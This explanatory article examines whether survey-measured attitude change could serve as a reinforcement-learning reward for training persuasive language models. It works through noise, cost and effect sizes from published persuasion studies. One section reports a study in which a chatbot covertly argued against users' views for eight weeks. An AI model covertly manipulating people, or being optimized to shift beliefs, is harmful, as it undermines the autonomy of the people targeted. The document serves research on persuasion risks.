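# Measured attitude change as a reward signal: statistical power, cost and validity

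## How a survey answer becomes a reward

Survey researchers measure attitude change by asking a person the same question before and after they hear a case for one side, then taking the difference between the two answers. Political scientists and psychologists have used this method for decades to compare speeches, leaflets and advertisements. More recently they have used it to study how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, persuade people. These models can argue in conversation for whatever position they are instructed to take.

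The same measurement could also be used to train such a model. Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and small adjustments make the kinds of output with high rewards more likely. Nearly any measurement can supply the reward, including how far a listener moved on a survey scale. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published only 24 example conversations from their experiments. They held back the rest partly because transcripts often contain personal data, and partly because transcripts paired with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a persuasion model.

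How well such training would work depends a good deal on statistics. People's survey answers change for many reasons, and the training procedure receives only a number that doesn't show which of them caused the change.

### One measurement from start to finish

Take an invented respondent, Anna, who joins a paid online survey and reads the statement "The government should tax sugary drinks." She drags a slider to 40, on a scale where 0 means complete opposition and 100 complete support. This is her starting attitude rating. (Real studies often ask several versions of the question and average them. Hackenburg and colleagues used three items for each policy.)

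Software then assigns Anna at random to one of two groups, called arms. People in one arm talk with the persuader, here an AI model instructed to argue for the tax. People in the other arm, the control group, hear no argument about the tax. In the 2026 experiments, they chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, so that they too spent time talking to a chatbot between the two ratings. Random assignment means that neither Anna nor the researcher chooses her arm. Wavering people, stubborn people and people who click carelessly therefore end up in both arms, in similar proportions if the arms are large, and the only systematic difference between the arms is what happens after assignment.

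Anna draws the persuader, has her conversation and answers the question again. This time she puts the slider at 55. Her attitude change is 55 − 40 = 15 points.

To use that 15 in training, a developer assigns it as the reward for the text the model wrote for Anna. The training procedure takes a batch, which is a set of conversations scored this way, and computes one update, a small change to the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine what it writes). The update makes outputs with above-average rewards slightly more probable and the others slightly less. The updated model then talks to new people. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research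 on automatically computed rewards, describes this calculation.

### Three quantities that look alike

Five more invented people took the same survey as Anna.

| Respondent | Arm | First rating | Second rating | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Persuader | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Ben | Persuader | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Carla | Persuader | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| David | Control | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Ewa | Control | 28 | 40 | +12 |
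| Farid | Control | 54 | 48 | −6 |

The mean second rating is 52 in the persuader arm and 47 in the control arm, so the estimated persuasion effect is 52 − 47 = 5 points. Anna's attitude change was 15 points, three times the estimated effect. Carla and Ben both heard the whole case about sugar, but Carla moved less than Ewa, who heard nothing about it, and Ben moved away from the persuader's position.

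These individual changes don't measure the conversation's effect on each person. The effect on Anna would be the difference between her second rating and the one she would have given in the control arm, but she never gave that control rating. It might have been 43, or it might have been 55, in which case the persuader had no effect on her rating.

Averaging over the persuader arm alone doesn't solve the problem either. The mean change there is 8 points, but the control arm rose by 3 without any persuasion, perhaps because people thought again or read the question differently the second time. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe the same mistake in a trial of an anti-ageing cream. Wrinkles improved significantly (by more than chance would readily produce) among people using the cream, but not among those using a placebo.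 The press reported that the cream was proven to work, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. Bland and Altman then simulated two groups of 30 people with identical treatments and the same expected rise in scores. In 37% of 10,000 runs, one group showed a significant rise and the other did not.

(The invented arms both start from a mean of 44, which keeps the subtraction honest. Real arms differ a little by luck, and researchers correct for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared final ratings between arms while adjusting for where each person began.)

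How far should anyone trust the 5 points? That takes two more terms, which people mix up often enough that *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial for medical researchers, counts the confusion among the most common data entry errors in its field. The standard deviation describes how widely individual values scatter around their mean. For the three changes in the persuader arm it is 8.9 points. The standard error describes the precision of the mean itself, in other words how much the mean would vary if somebody repeated the survey with fresh respondents. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

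$$\text{standard error} = \frac{8.9}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 5.1$$

The control arm's standard error, calculated the same way, is 5.2, so the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(5.1² + 5.2²), or about 7.3 points. An estimate of 5 with a standard error of 7.3 is compatible with a strong persuader, an ineffective one, or one that puts people off. Halving the standard error would take four times as many respondents, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

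Suppose a second persuader, such as a newer version of the model, is tested too, and people in its arm finish at a mean of 54. Its persuasion effect is 7 points, 2 more than the first persuader's. The control group's mean cancels out of that difference, since (54 − 47) − (52 − 47) = 54 − 52. This is why Hackenburg and colleagues could leave the control group out of their 2025 comparisons between ways of training a persuader. They needed it only to measure how much any of the persuaders changed people's attitudes.

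Reinforcement learning runs on differences between candidates. An update depends on which outputs scored better than which others, and taking 3 points off every reward to allow for the drift in the control arm would leave the comparison exactly as it was. What remains is the scatter between people. In symbols, the reward from one conversation is

$$r = d + e + u$$

where *d* is the drift that would have happened anyway, *e* is the average effect of that particular text, and *u* is everything peculiar to the person who read it, including how receptive they happen to be. A batch consisting of Anna, Ben and Carla has a mean reward of 8, so the update would push toward Anna's text with a weight of +7 and away from Ben's with a weight of −10. If the model had sent all three of them the same message word for word, the numbers could have come out the same.

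The reward can still be useful. If people are randomly assigned to texts, *u* is unrelated to the quality of the text and averages out over enough conversations. Once the common drift is removed, one person's attitude change is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the effect. The practical problem is how many people must be measured to get a reliable average.

### Compared with a test that a computer can run

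Much recent progress in AI has come from rewards that don't require people. For example, a model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI is easiest to train on tasks with five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Attitude ratings meet the last condition fairly well, because a scale from 0 to 100 can separate a good argument from a slightly better one, which a single pass-or-fail test can't do. They meet the third acceptably, since thousands of people can take a survey on the same day, but they have trouble with the other three.

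Noise is the most obvious difference. The same program run twice through the same tests normally gets the same verdict, whereas the same message sent to Anna and Ben can earn 15 and −2. Automatic checkers also make mistakes, sometimes many. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. But a checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" will do so every time, and an engineer can find the fault and fix it. An engineer can't fix the variation between respondents. Respondents also can't be reset. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), lists a resettable environment as one condition for this kind of training, so that each new attempt can begin from the same place. A respondent who has heard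 one version of the argument can't unhear it before the next.

A survey answer also costs more to collect than a software test result, which takes only a little computing time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants in their 2026 experiments about £12 an hour, and the median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, one noisy measurement costs roughly £2.80 in pay, excluding time spent on the questionnaire and the recruitment platform's fees.

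Even if the developer uses a rating taken straight after the conversation, the same 14 minutes are the minimum delay before an update. If enough people are waiting, running many conversations in parallel keeps a batch from taking much longer, but the update can't begin until those conversations have finished. Rewarding lasting change would mean waiting for a later survey, which in those experiments came five to ten months after people had discussed the policies.

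Machine-checkable rewards have the smallest lead on the last count, whether the score measures what the developer wants. Passing the tests is only a proxy for being correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for one collection of programming exercises accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected, though on inspection only about half of those programs were really wrong. Someone can catch such errors by writing more tests or reading the code, but a rating is a proxy for a belief, and there is no answer key for beliefs. Often the rating is also a proxy for an action, such as voting or donating. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and actions such as signing a real petition, and found no evidence that the versions of the AI with larger effects on attitudes had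 larger effects on actions. They compared only 15 conditions in one study and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a modest correlation. Still, a developer who rewarded ratings would have little reason to expect more signatures as a result.

### Three ways to use the measurements

The most direct method rewards each conversation according to the attitude change of the respondent who took part in it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, does something similar with its customers' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and releases the result. They call the signal noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. Cursor can collect large batches because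 its customers already use the product for their work. A developer rewarding attitude change would have to recruit every respondent, and recruit again for each update, because the method works best when the reactions are to the current version of the model.

Alternatively, a developer can compare a few candidates (messages, prompts or whole model versions) instead of scoring single conversations. Software randomly assigns respondents to the candidates, and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean rating. Each score averages hundreds of people's ratings instead of relying on one person's, so it is far more reliable. However, this method produces far fewer scores, and the developer can only choose among candidates that already exist. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight rhetorical strategies this way in 2025.

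They also tried keeping the best conversations instead of the best candidate, by training models to imitate a curated set of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round. To the extent that conversations are selected based on one person's attitude change, the set will include some with good arguments, but also a fair number with people like Ewa, whose attitudes were about to change whatever anybody said to them.

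The remaining option is to train a reward model, a second AI model that learns from past measurements to predict the reward of a text no respondent has seen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to make chatbots helpful and polite, usually works this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting reward as at best a proxy for the real objective. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from records of advertisements that differed only in their wording. Thousands of Facebook users had seen each text, so the reward model could learn from average click rates. The researchers used clicks because purchases, which the advertisers cared about more, were too rare to measure reliably even with that many users. They then used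 the reward model's scores to update the model that writes the ads. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used their reward model to pick the most promising of several candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, without changing the persuader's parameters.

With a reward model, the developer pays respondents once, and further scores need only computing time. The same text always gets the same score, so the scatter between Anna and Ben disappears from the reward. But the reward model makes mistakes of its own and repeats them, like the checker that rejects "0.5". Gupta and Joshi found in the 58 studies they surveyed that random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that reward bad outputs, and that the model being trained can learn to trigger, may stall or wreck training.

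## How large persuasion effects are

The number of people a developer would have to measure depends on the size of the difference they need to detect. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best source for those sizes because the researchers tested 19 language models using the same procedure. The three experiments, all in the UK, covered 707 political issues with a combined sample of 76,977. Respondents rated statements about an issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for a position the researchers had chosen. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

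Some respondents only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models. Their final ratings were 6.1 points higher than the control group's. A conversation with GPT-4o added another 2.9 points, for an effect of about 9. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 more. The strongest model without extra training in persuasion, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, reached 11.8. (After a month, 36 to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.)

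So a few minutes with a chatbot can move the average rating by about a tenth of the scale.

### The differences that training needs

Training runs on differences between candidates, and any competent persuader earns most of those 9 points. The differences are a good deal smaller.

Among the leading models in the 2025 experiments, the biggest gap was between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. They are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a head-to-head comparison. (Subtracting the two published effects, 11.76 and 8.62, gives 3.14, so the answer depends a little on how one does the comparison.)

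Changing the instructions made less difference. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence gained 2.3 points over one that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The next-best prompt gained 1.4, and a few did worse than the basic one. Personalization gained 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. It involved giving the model the respondent's starting rating and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment gained 0.26 points, which is compatible with no gain. Choosing replies with a reward model worked better, at least for the openly available models.

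Differences in persuasiveness within a training batch are probably smaller than even 3.5 points. Those two OpenAI versions were more than seven months apart, whereas the outputs in a batch come from a single model, often in response to a single prompt. However, a model's average may hide differences between individual conversations. Across eight rhetorical strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the same relationship held between individual conversations, one with five more claims would be about 1.5 points more persuasive, but a comparison of strategies can't establish that it does.

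An experiment can easily show that persuasion works without showing which version works best. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told the AI to keep its replies short, belief fell by 13.8 points from before the conversation to after it. When they warned people that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Both falls are far too large to be due to chance, but neither version differed detectably from the standard one. Short replies reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard version, and the warning version reduced it by 1.8 points less, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. Of all the variations tested, only removing the facts made a credible difference.

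### How much advertisements differ

Political campaigns face a similar problem when choosing which ad to broadcast. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on a commercial testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The data came from the platform's complete archive of such tests, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavorable results. Respondents watched either an ad or a public service video on a topic such as texting while driving, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average ad raised this likelihood by 2.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale in the 2018 races, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race.

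For a developer the more useful result is how much the ads differed from one another. The scatter in the estimated effects exaggerates this, because every estimate has a random error of its own. Hewitt and colleagues therefore estimated the spread of the true effects, for which the usual symbol is τ (tau). In the simplest case, where every estimate is equally precise,

$$\tau^2 = (\text{standard deviation of the estimates})^2 - (\text{standard error of each estimate})^2$$

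If a set of ads had estimated effects with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each estimate had a standard error of 4, then τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, would be √(25 − 16) = 3 points. For the real ads, τ was 1.4 points in 2018, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two groups of 2020 races. These values are about half the average effect. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 figure from the 1.5 given in the article's text.) For the 2020 races below the presidency, the data are also compatible with a τ of zero, which would mean that the ads were all equally effective and the money spent testing them was wasted.

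Campaigns apparently can't skip testing and rely on rules about what makes a good ad. Hewitt and colleagues checked features such as tone, emotion, messenger and the use of facts, and found a statistically significant relationship that held up across elections in only one of 39 comparisons. Pushier ads made people view the candidate more favorably, but the same pattern didn't appear in vote choice. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck published results from 59 experiments on political advertising in 2020, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as offering limited evidence at best that the messenger, sender or tone matters. A developer who wants to know which of two messages persuades better will probably have to measure them too.

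### Larger effects in 2026

Newer models move ratings further. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments on ten UK policies using models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Across the first two experiments, the AI moved ratings by 13.9 points relative to the control group. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them, moved them by 8.3.

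The AI therefore beat the debaters by 4.6 points, or by 6.0 counting only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. A gap of that size is easy to detect with a thousand conversations per group. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight more hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.5 to 2.5. The coaching may have helped, but about 2,100 conversations weren't enough to tell.

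In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated τ for human persuaders, the standard deviation of individuals' true effects within a group such as the debaters or the online workers. It was about 0.7 points when they pooled the groups, or roughly a tenth of the average human effect, compared with half for the ads. For the debaters alone, the estimate was zero. A developer therefore can't assume that persuaders with a large average effect differ much from one another. Their effects can differ a lot when the persuaders differ in some obvious way. When the researchers held the AI to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points.

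Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that current models differ in persuasiveness. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, the seven models they tested were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Among the models, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

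In all these experiments, people talked with a persuader about a single subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary chatbot use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

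### Why the numbers disagree

The 21-point figure is much larger than any attitude effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but it is on a different scale. On a yes/no question, a change in someone's opinion counts only if they switch sides, however small the change. If a hundred people all went from 48 to 53 on a 0 to 100 scale, the mean rating would rise by 5 points, while the share in favor would go from none to all. Real opinions are more spread out, so the discrepancy is usually smaller. When Hewitt and colleagues reduced the answers in the 2020 races below the presidency to for, against or undecided, the average effect rose from 1.2 points to 1.5.

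Velez and colleagues also report their effects in standard deviations of the attitude measure, 0.36 for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert arguments. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect would be about 11 points for the open conversation, which fits the other experiments well, and about 1 point for the covert arguments.

Format explains much of the remaining variation in effect size. Conversations persuade more than short messages, and assigned conversations persuade more than arguments made only when the user brings up the subject. Effects are smaller still outside surveys. In the calculations behind their advice to campaigns, Hewitt and colleagues assume that an ad's effect in the field is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in AI studies don't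 carry over to the real world either. A developer who collected reactions from ordinary users, as Cursor does for its coding assistant, would avoid paying respondents but would get a much weaker training signal.

Effects also vary by topic. People seem harder to persuade about presidential candidates than about many policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that chatbots in US experiments by Lin and colleagues shifted support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations of about six minutes. Those conversations were shorter than the ones about UK policies, so the topic may not explain the whole difference. Even among the ten UK policies, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

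The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who signed up for online studies, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

These differences between topics and respondents are a problem for training because they can be larger than the differences between candidates. A mediocre argument could earn a higher reward than an excellent one if it addresses a policy on which attitudes are easier to change. Comparing candidates on the same policy and scale, with respondents randomly assigned to them, removes that systematic advantage.

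The table separates effects against a control group from differences between candidates. Figures are points on a 0 to 100 scale unless marked.

| Comparison | Points | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | Against control | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | about 9 | Against control | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Strongest model without persuasion training | 11.8 | Against control | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
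| Conversation with newer AI models | 13.9 | Against control | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Conversation with an elite debater | 8.3 | Against control | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Average campaign ad | 0.8 to 2.3 | Against control | Hewitt and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 (yes/no question) | Against control | Velez and colleagues |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 (yes/no question) | Against control | Velez and colleagues |
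| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 | Between candidates | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Between candidates | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Information prompt and basic prompt | 2.3 | Between candidates | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Debaters after and before coaching | 1.0 (may be zero) | Between candidates | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| With and without personalization | 0.4 | Between candidates | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
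| Spread between campaign ads (τ) | 0.3 to 1.4 | Between candidates | Hewitt and colleagues |
| Spread between human persuaders of one type (τ) | about 0.7 | Between candidates | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

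## How noisy one person's rating is, and what reduces the noise

Most of the differences between candidates in the table above are smaller than 4 points. The final ratings in the 2025 experiments have a standard deviation of roughly 22 points. A developer can reduce that to about 15 by asking for a rating before the conversation as well as after it. Reducing it much further is difficult, because much of the remaining variation comes from real differences in how people respond to the same persuader.

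### Why two people finish in different places

Suppose Anna gives a final rating of 55 and another respondent, who talked with the same model, gives 80. They may have discussed different policies, and some policies are more popular than others to begin with. They may also have long held different attitudes, since someone who has wanted a sugar tax for years will rate it highly after almost any conversation.

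Part of the gap could be random error in answering. Anna has no exact number in her head, so she might drag the slider to 55 today and 61 tomorrow without having changed her mind. The argument may also have affected one person more than the other.

If these sources are unrelated, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

$$V_{\text{final}} = V_{\text{issue}} + V_{\text{person}} + V_{\text{error}} + V_{\text{response}}$$

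A first rating accounts for most of the issue and person terms, because Anna's 40 already reflects how popular the policy is and how she feels about it. Better questions reduce the error term. Neither reduces the noise from differences in how people respond to the persuader, which only appear once the persuader starts talking.

### Working out σ

The usual symbol for the spread of final ratings that remains after allowing for the starting rating is σ (sigma), the residual standard deviation. Its size follows from the standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues published. With *n* people in each of two arms, the standard error of the difference between the arms is σ√(2/*n*). Their comparison of the two GPT-4o versions had about 5,300 people per arm and a standard error of 0.30, so

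$$\sigma = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{2/5300}} \approx 15.4 \text{ points}$$

Another of their comparisons, between open models with and without a reward model choosing the replies, had about 9,700 people per arm and a standard error of 0.22. That implies a standard deviation of 15.3 for one person's rating. The same comparison among commercial models gives 16, so 15 is a fair round number, though slightly low.

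The newer GPT-4o's 3.5-point lead over the older one is small compared with that spread. If two random people each talked with a different version, and ratings followed a bell curve, the person who talked with the newer version would end with the higher rating about 56% of the time, even after adjusting for their starting ratings, compared with 50% by chance.

### What a first rating removes

If people who start high also tend to finish high, a straight line can predict the final rating from the starting one. The share of the variance that the line accounts for is ρ², where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two ratings. The rest, 1 − ρ², is left over:

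$$\sigma = \sigma_{\text{raw}} \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With a raw standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8, σ is 25 × 0.6 = 15 points. The variance falls by 64% and the standard deviation by 40%.

Those inputs keep the arithmetic simple and are also realistic. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran the same political experiments with and without a first rating. The table shows the spread of answers in three of those experiments, converted to a 0 to 100 scale, after adjusting for respondents' politics. Each arrow goes from the figure without a first rating to the figure with one.

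| Topic | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 25.0 → 14.7 | 24.8 → 13.6 | 28.4 → 20.0 |
| Importing prescription drugs | 25.2 → 14.8 | 26.2 → 12.5 | 26.9 → 17.9 |
| Genetically modified organisms | 27.2 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 16.2 | 29.7 → 21.2 |

The columns are different sources of respondents. AmeriSpeak recruits its members by random sampling, while people sign themselves up for Prolific and Lucid. Lucid's respondents were less attentive than Prolific's, failing an average of 0.68 of six quality checks compared with 0.12. Lucid's answers remained the noisiest even after Jordan and colleagues removed anyone who had failed two or more checks. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited from Prolific in 2025 and turned away people who couldn't write a coherent answer to a short question. A developer using a cheaper source might well get a σ closer to 20.

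The 2025 persuasion experiments reach 15 from a slightly different starting point. In the comparison of open models, the starting rating's coefficient was 146.4 times its standard error, with about 19,300 degrees of freedom. This implies a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{146.4}{\sqrt{146.4^2 + 19{,}300}} \approx 0.73$$

and therefore a raw standard deviation of about 22 points. So the ratings were a little less spread out than in the example, but the first rating also predicted the final one less well.

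### Subtracting the first rating or adjusting for it

Attitude change subtracts the whole starting rating, which differs slightly from adjusting for it. In the same comparison of open models, people who started one point higher finished only 0.79 points higher on average. For models without any training in persuasion, the predicted final rating was 19.6 + 0.79 × the starting rating.

People who start low tend to rise more, partly because they have more room to rise. Random error also contributes, since someone who gives an unusually low first answer by accident will probably give a more typical one the second time.

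Here is what happens to the three invented respondents who talked with the persuader, if that prediction applies to them.

| Respondent | First rating | Final rating | Attitude change | Predicted final rating | Final minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 55 | +15 | 51.2 | +3.8 |
| Ben | 62 | 60 | −2 | 68.6 | −8.6 |
| Carla | 30 | 41 | +11 | 43.3 | −2.3 |

Carla's gain of 11 points was below average for her starting score, since someone who starts at 30 normally gains 13. A person who starts at 40 gains about 4 points more than one who starts at 60, regardless of which of the two texts is better. That gap is larger than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

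Over a whole experiment, adjustment improves on subtraction by less than this example suggests. If first and final ratings are equally spread out and have correlation ρ, subtraction leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the raw variance and adjustment leaves 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction leaves all of the variance and adjustment leaves 75%. At 0.8, they leave 40% and 36%. In the data from Hackenburg and colleagues, subtraction would give a standard deviation of about 15.8 points, compared with 15.3 for adjustment. Adjustment is still the better choice, since it needs no extra data.

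To pick the most persuasive dialogues for a model to imitate, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each final rating from the starting rating, the policy, demographics and several other answers, then kept the conversations whose final ratings exceeded the prediction by the most. Training on these conversations made the model only slightly more persuasive, perhaps because this adjustment can't separate a good argument from an unusually receptive listener.

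### Much of what remains isn't error

The control group makes it possible to estimate how much of σ comes from differences in receptiveness. Its ratings contain random error and any drift during the survey, but no differences in response to an argument.

When two arms have different spreads, the squared standard error of the difference between them is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{persuaded}}^2}{n_{\text{persuaded}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{control}}^2}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

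For the newer GPT-4o without a reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues had about 2,670 people in the persuaded arm and 1,050 in the control arm, and the difference between the arms had a standard error of 0.43 points. If σ in the persuaded arm was 15.4 points, then σ in the control arm must have been about 10. The same calculation for their other models gives values nearer 9.

Persuasion therefore makes people's final ratings much more varied. The variance rises from around 90 to around 240, and the extra 150 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 points in how much people responded. The average effect in these conversations was around 10 points, so with that much spread, quite a few people must have moved more than 20 points toward the persuader's position, while others didn't move or moved away from it.

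The persuader's approach explained very little of this variation. The effects of the experiment's eight rhetorical strategies had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which accounts for 4 of the extra 150 in variance. The rest reflects differences between people, policies and individual conversations, as well as people who changed their answers for reasons other than being convinced.

Some people may be easier to persuade than others, whichever argument they hear. Knowing who they are then wouldn't help much in choosing the argument, which could explain why personalization gained only 0.4 points even though people differ so much in their responses. Hackenburg and colleagues read their result as support for theories in which different people respond to different messages in much the same way.

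Putting the estimates together gives a rough breakdown for one person's final rating after a conversation with a persuasive model.

| Part | Variance | Standard deviation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between people and between issues | 250 | 16 | A first rating |
| Differences in response to persuasion | 150 | 12 | Averaging over more people; comparing candidates on the same issue |
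| Random error and drift | 90 | 9.5 | More or clearer questions; attentive respondents |
| Total | 490 | 22 | |

The numbers are based on two experiments and several rounded standard errors, so each could easily be off by a fifth. Each person in these comparisons rated only one issue, so we also can't separate differences between people from differences between issues.

### Asking more than one question

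Asking several questions about the same policy reduces random error, because errors in the individual answers partly cancel when averaged. Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether people supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences, then reversed the second answer and averaged all three. The reversal also limits the damage from careless respondents. Someone who sets all three sliders to 80 without reading gets (80 + 20 + 80)/3 = 60, which is closer to the middle than 80.

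Psychologists call the share of the variance in a score that isn't random error its reliability. If any two questions correlate at *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* such questions:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

Suppose *r* is 0.5, so half the variance in each answer is error. One question has a reliability of 0.5, three together have 1.5/2 = 0.75 and nine have 4.5/5 = 0.9. The first extra questions help the most. The formula assumes that errors on different questions are independent, so it overestimates reliability if someone misunderstands the policy and the same misunderstanding affects every answer. It can also overestimate reliability when questions are nearly identical, because people may repeat their previous answer.

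For a persuasion reward, differences in response also limit how much extra questions help. If Hackenburg and colleagues had asked six questions instead of three, the error part of the variance might at best have halved, from 90 to 45, and σ would have fallen from about 15.4 to 14. Even a perfect questionnaire would leave the 12 points that come from differences in response.

### A saving of 98%, and how much of it carries over

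Much larger gains are possible in some kinds of research. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, studied experiments in which canvassers visit voters at home and researchers later survey those voters. Typically, researchers had done this with a single phone survey after the visit and one key question. Broockman and colleagues recommended four changes:

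- recruit people to online surveys from a defined list, such as the register of voters;
- survey them before the visit as well as after it;
- combine several questions into one score;
- where possible, visit the control group too, but talk about something unrelated, such as recycling.

The unrelated visit is a placebo. It shows which people in the control group would have opened the door to the persuaders, so the researchers can compare them with the people who did, without surveying anyone else.

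In the paper's main example, the cost of reaching a fixed level of precision fell 98%, from about $1,006,000 to $20,015. The changes are more effective together. In a real canvassing study, the correlation between first and later answers averaged 0.5 for single questions and reached 0.9 for the combined score, so a first survey would remove 25% of the variance with one question and 81% with the combined score.

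Most of the saving, however, comes from solving practical problems rather than from reducing noise in the ratings. If answers to the first survey had not predicted later answers at all, the cost under the researchers' formula would still be about $105,000, a tenfold saving. Canvassers in the example reach only a quarter of the people they try to visit, and only 7% of people answer a phone survey. These problems are much smaller in online persuasion experiments. In the 2025 experiments, fewer than 4% of people dropped out between assignment and the final rating.

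The remaining factor of five comes from the correlation of 0.9, which a developer with an effective persuader shouldn't expect to match. The abortion canvassing in that study had no detectable effect, so it did little to disturb people's answers. For the 2025 experiments, the estimates above also give a correlation of nearly 0.9 in the control group, but only 0.73 among people who talked with a persuader, because some of them changed their ratings a lot and others didn't. At 0.73, a first rating roughly halves the variance instead of cutting it to a fifth.

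More measurement isn't always worth paying for. Broockman and colleagues worked through a public health study in Liberia, where an online survey would have required giving people internet access. The cheapest design used a phone survey before and after the visit, a placebo and only one question. In another example, about information sent by post, some of the recommended changes raised the cost when used alone. In an online persuasion study, the first rating takes perhaps a minute of a session that the respondent has already joined, so its cost is rarely a concern.

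### Whether asking first changes the answer

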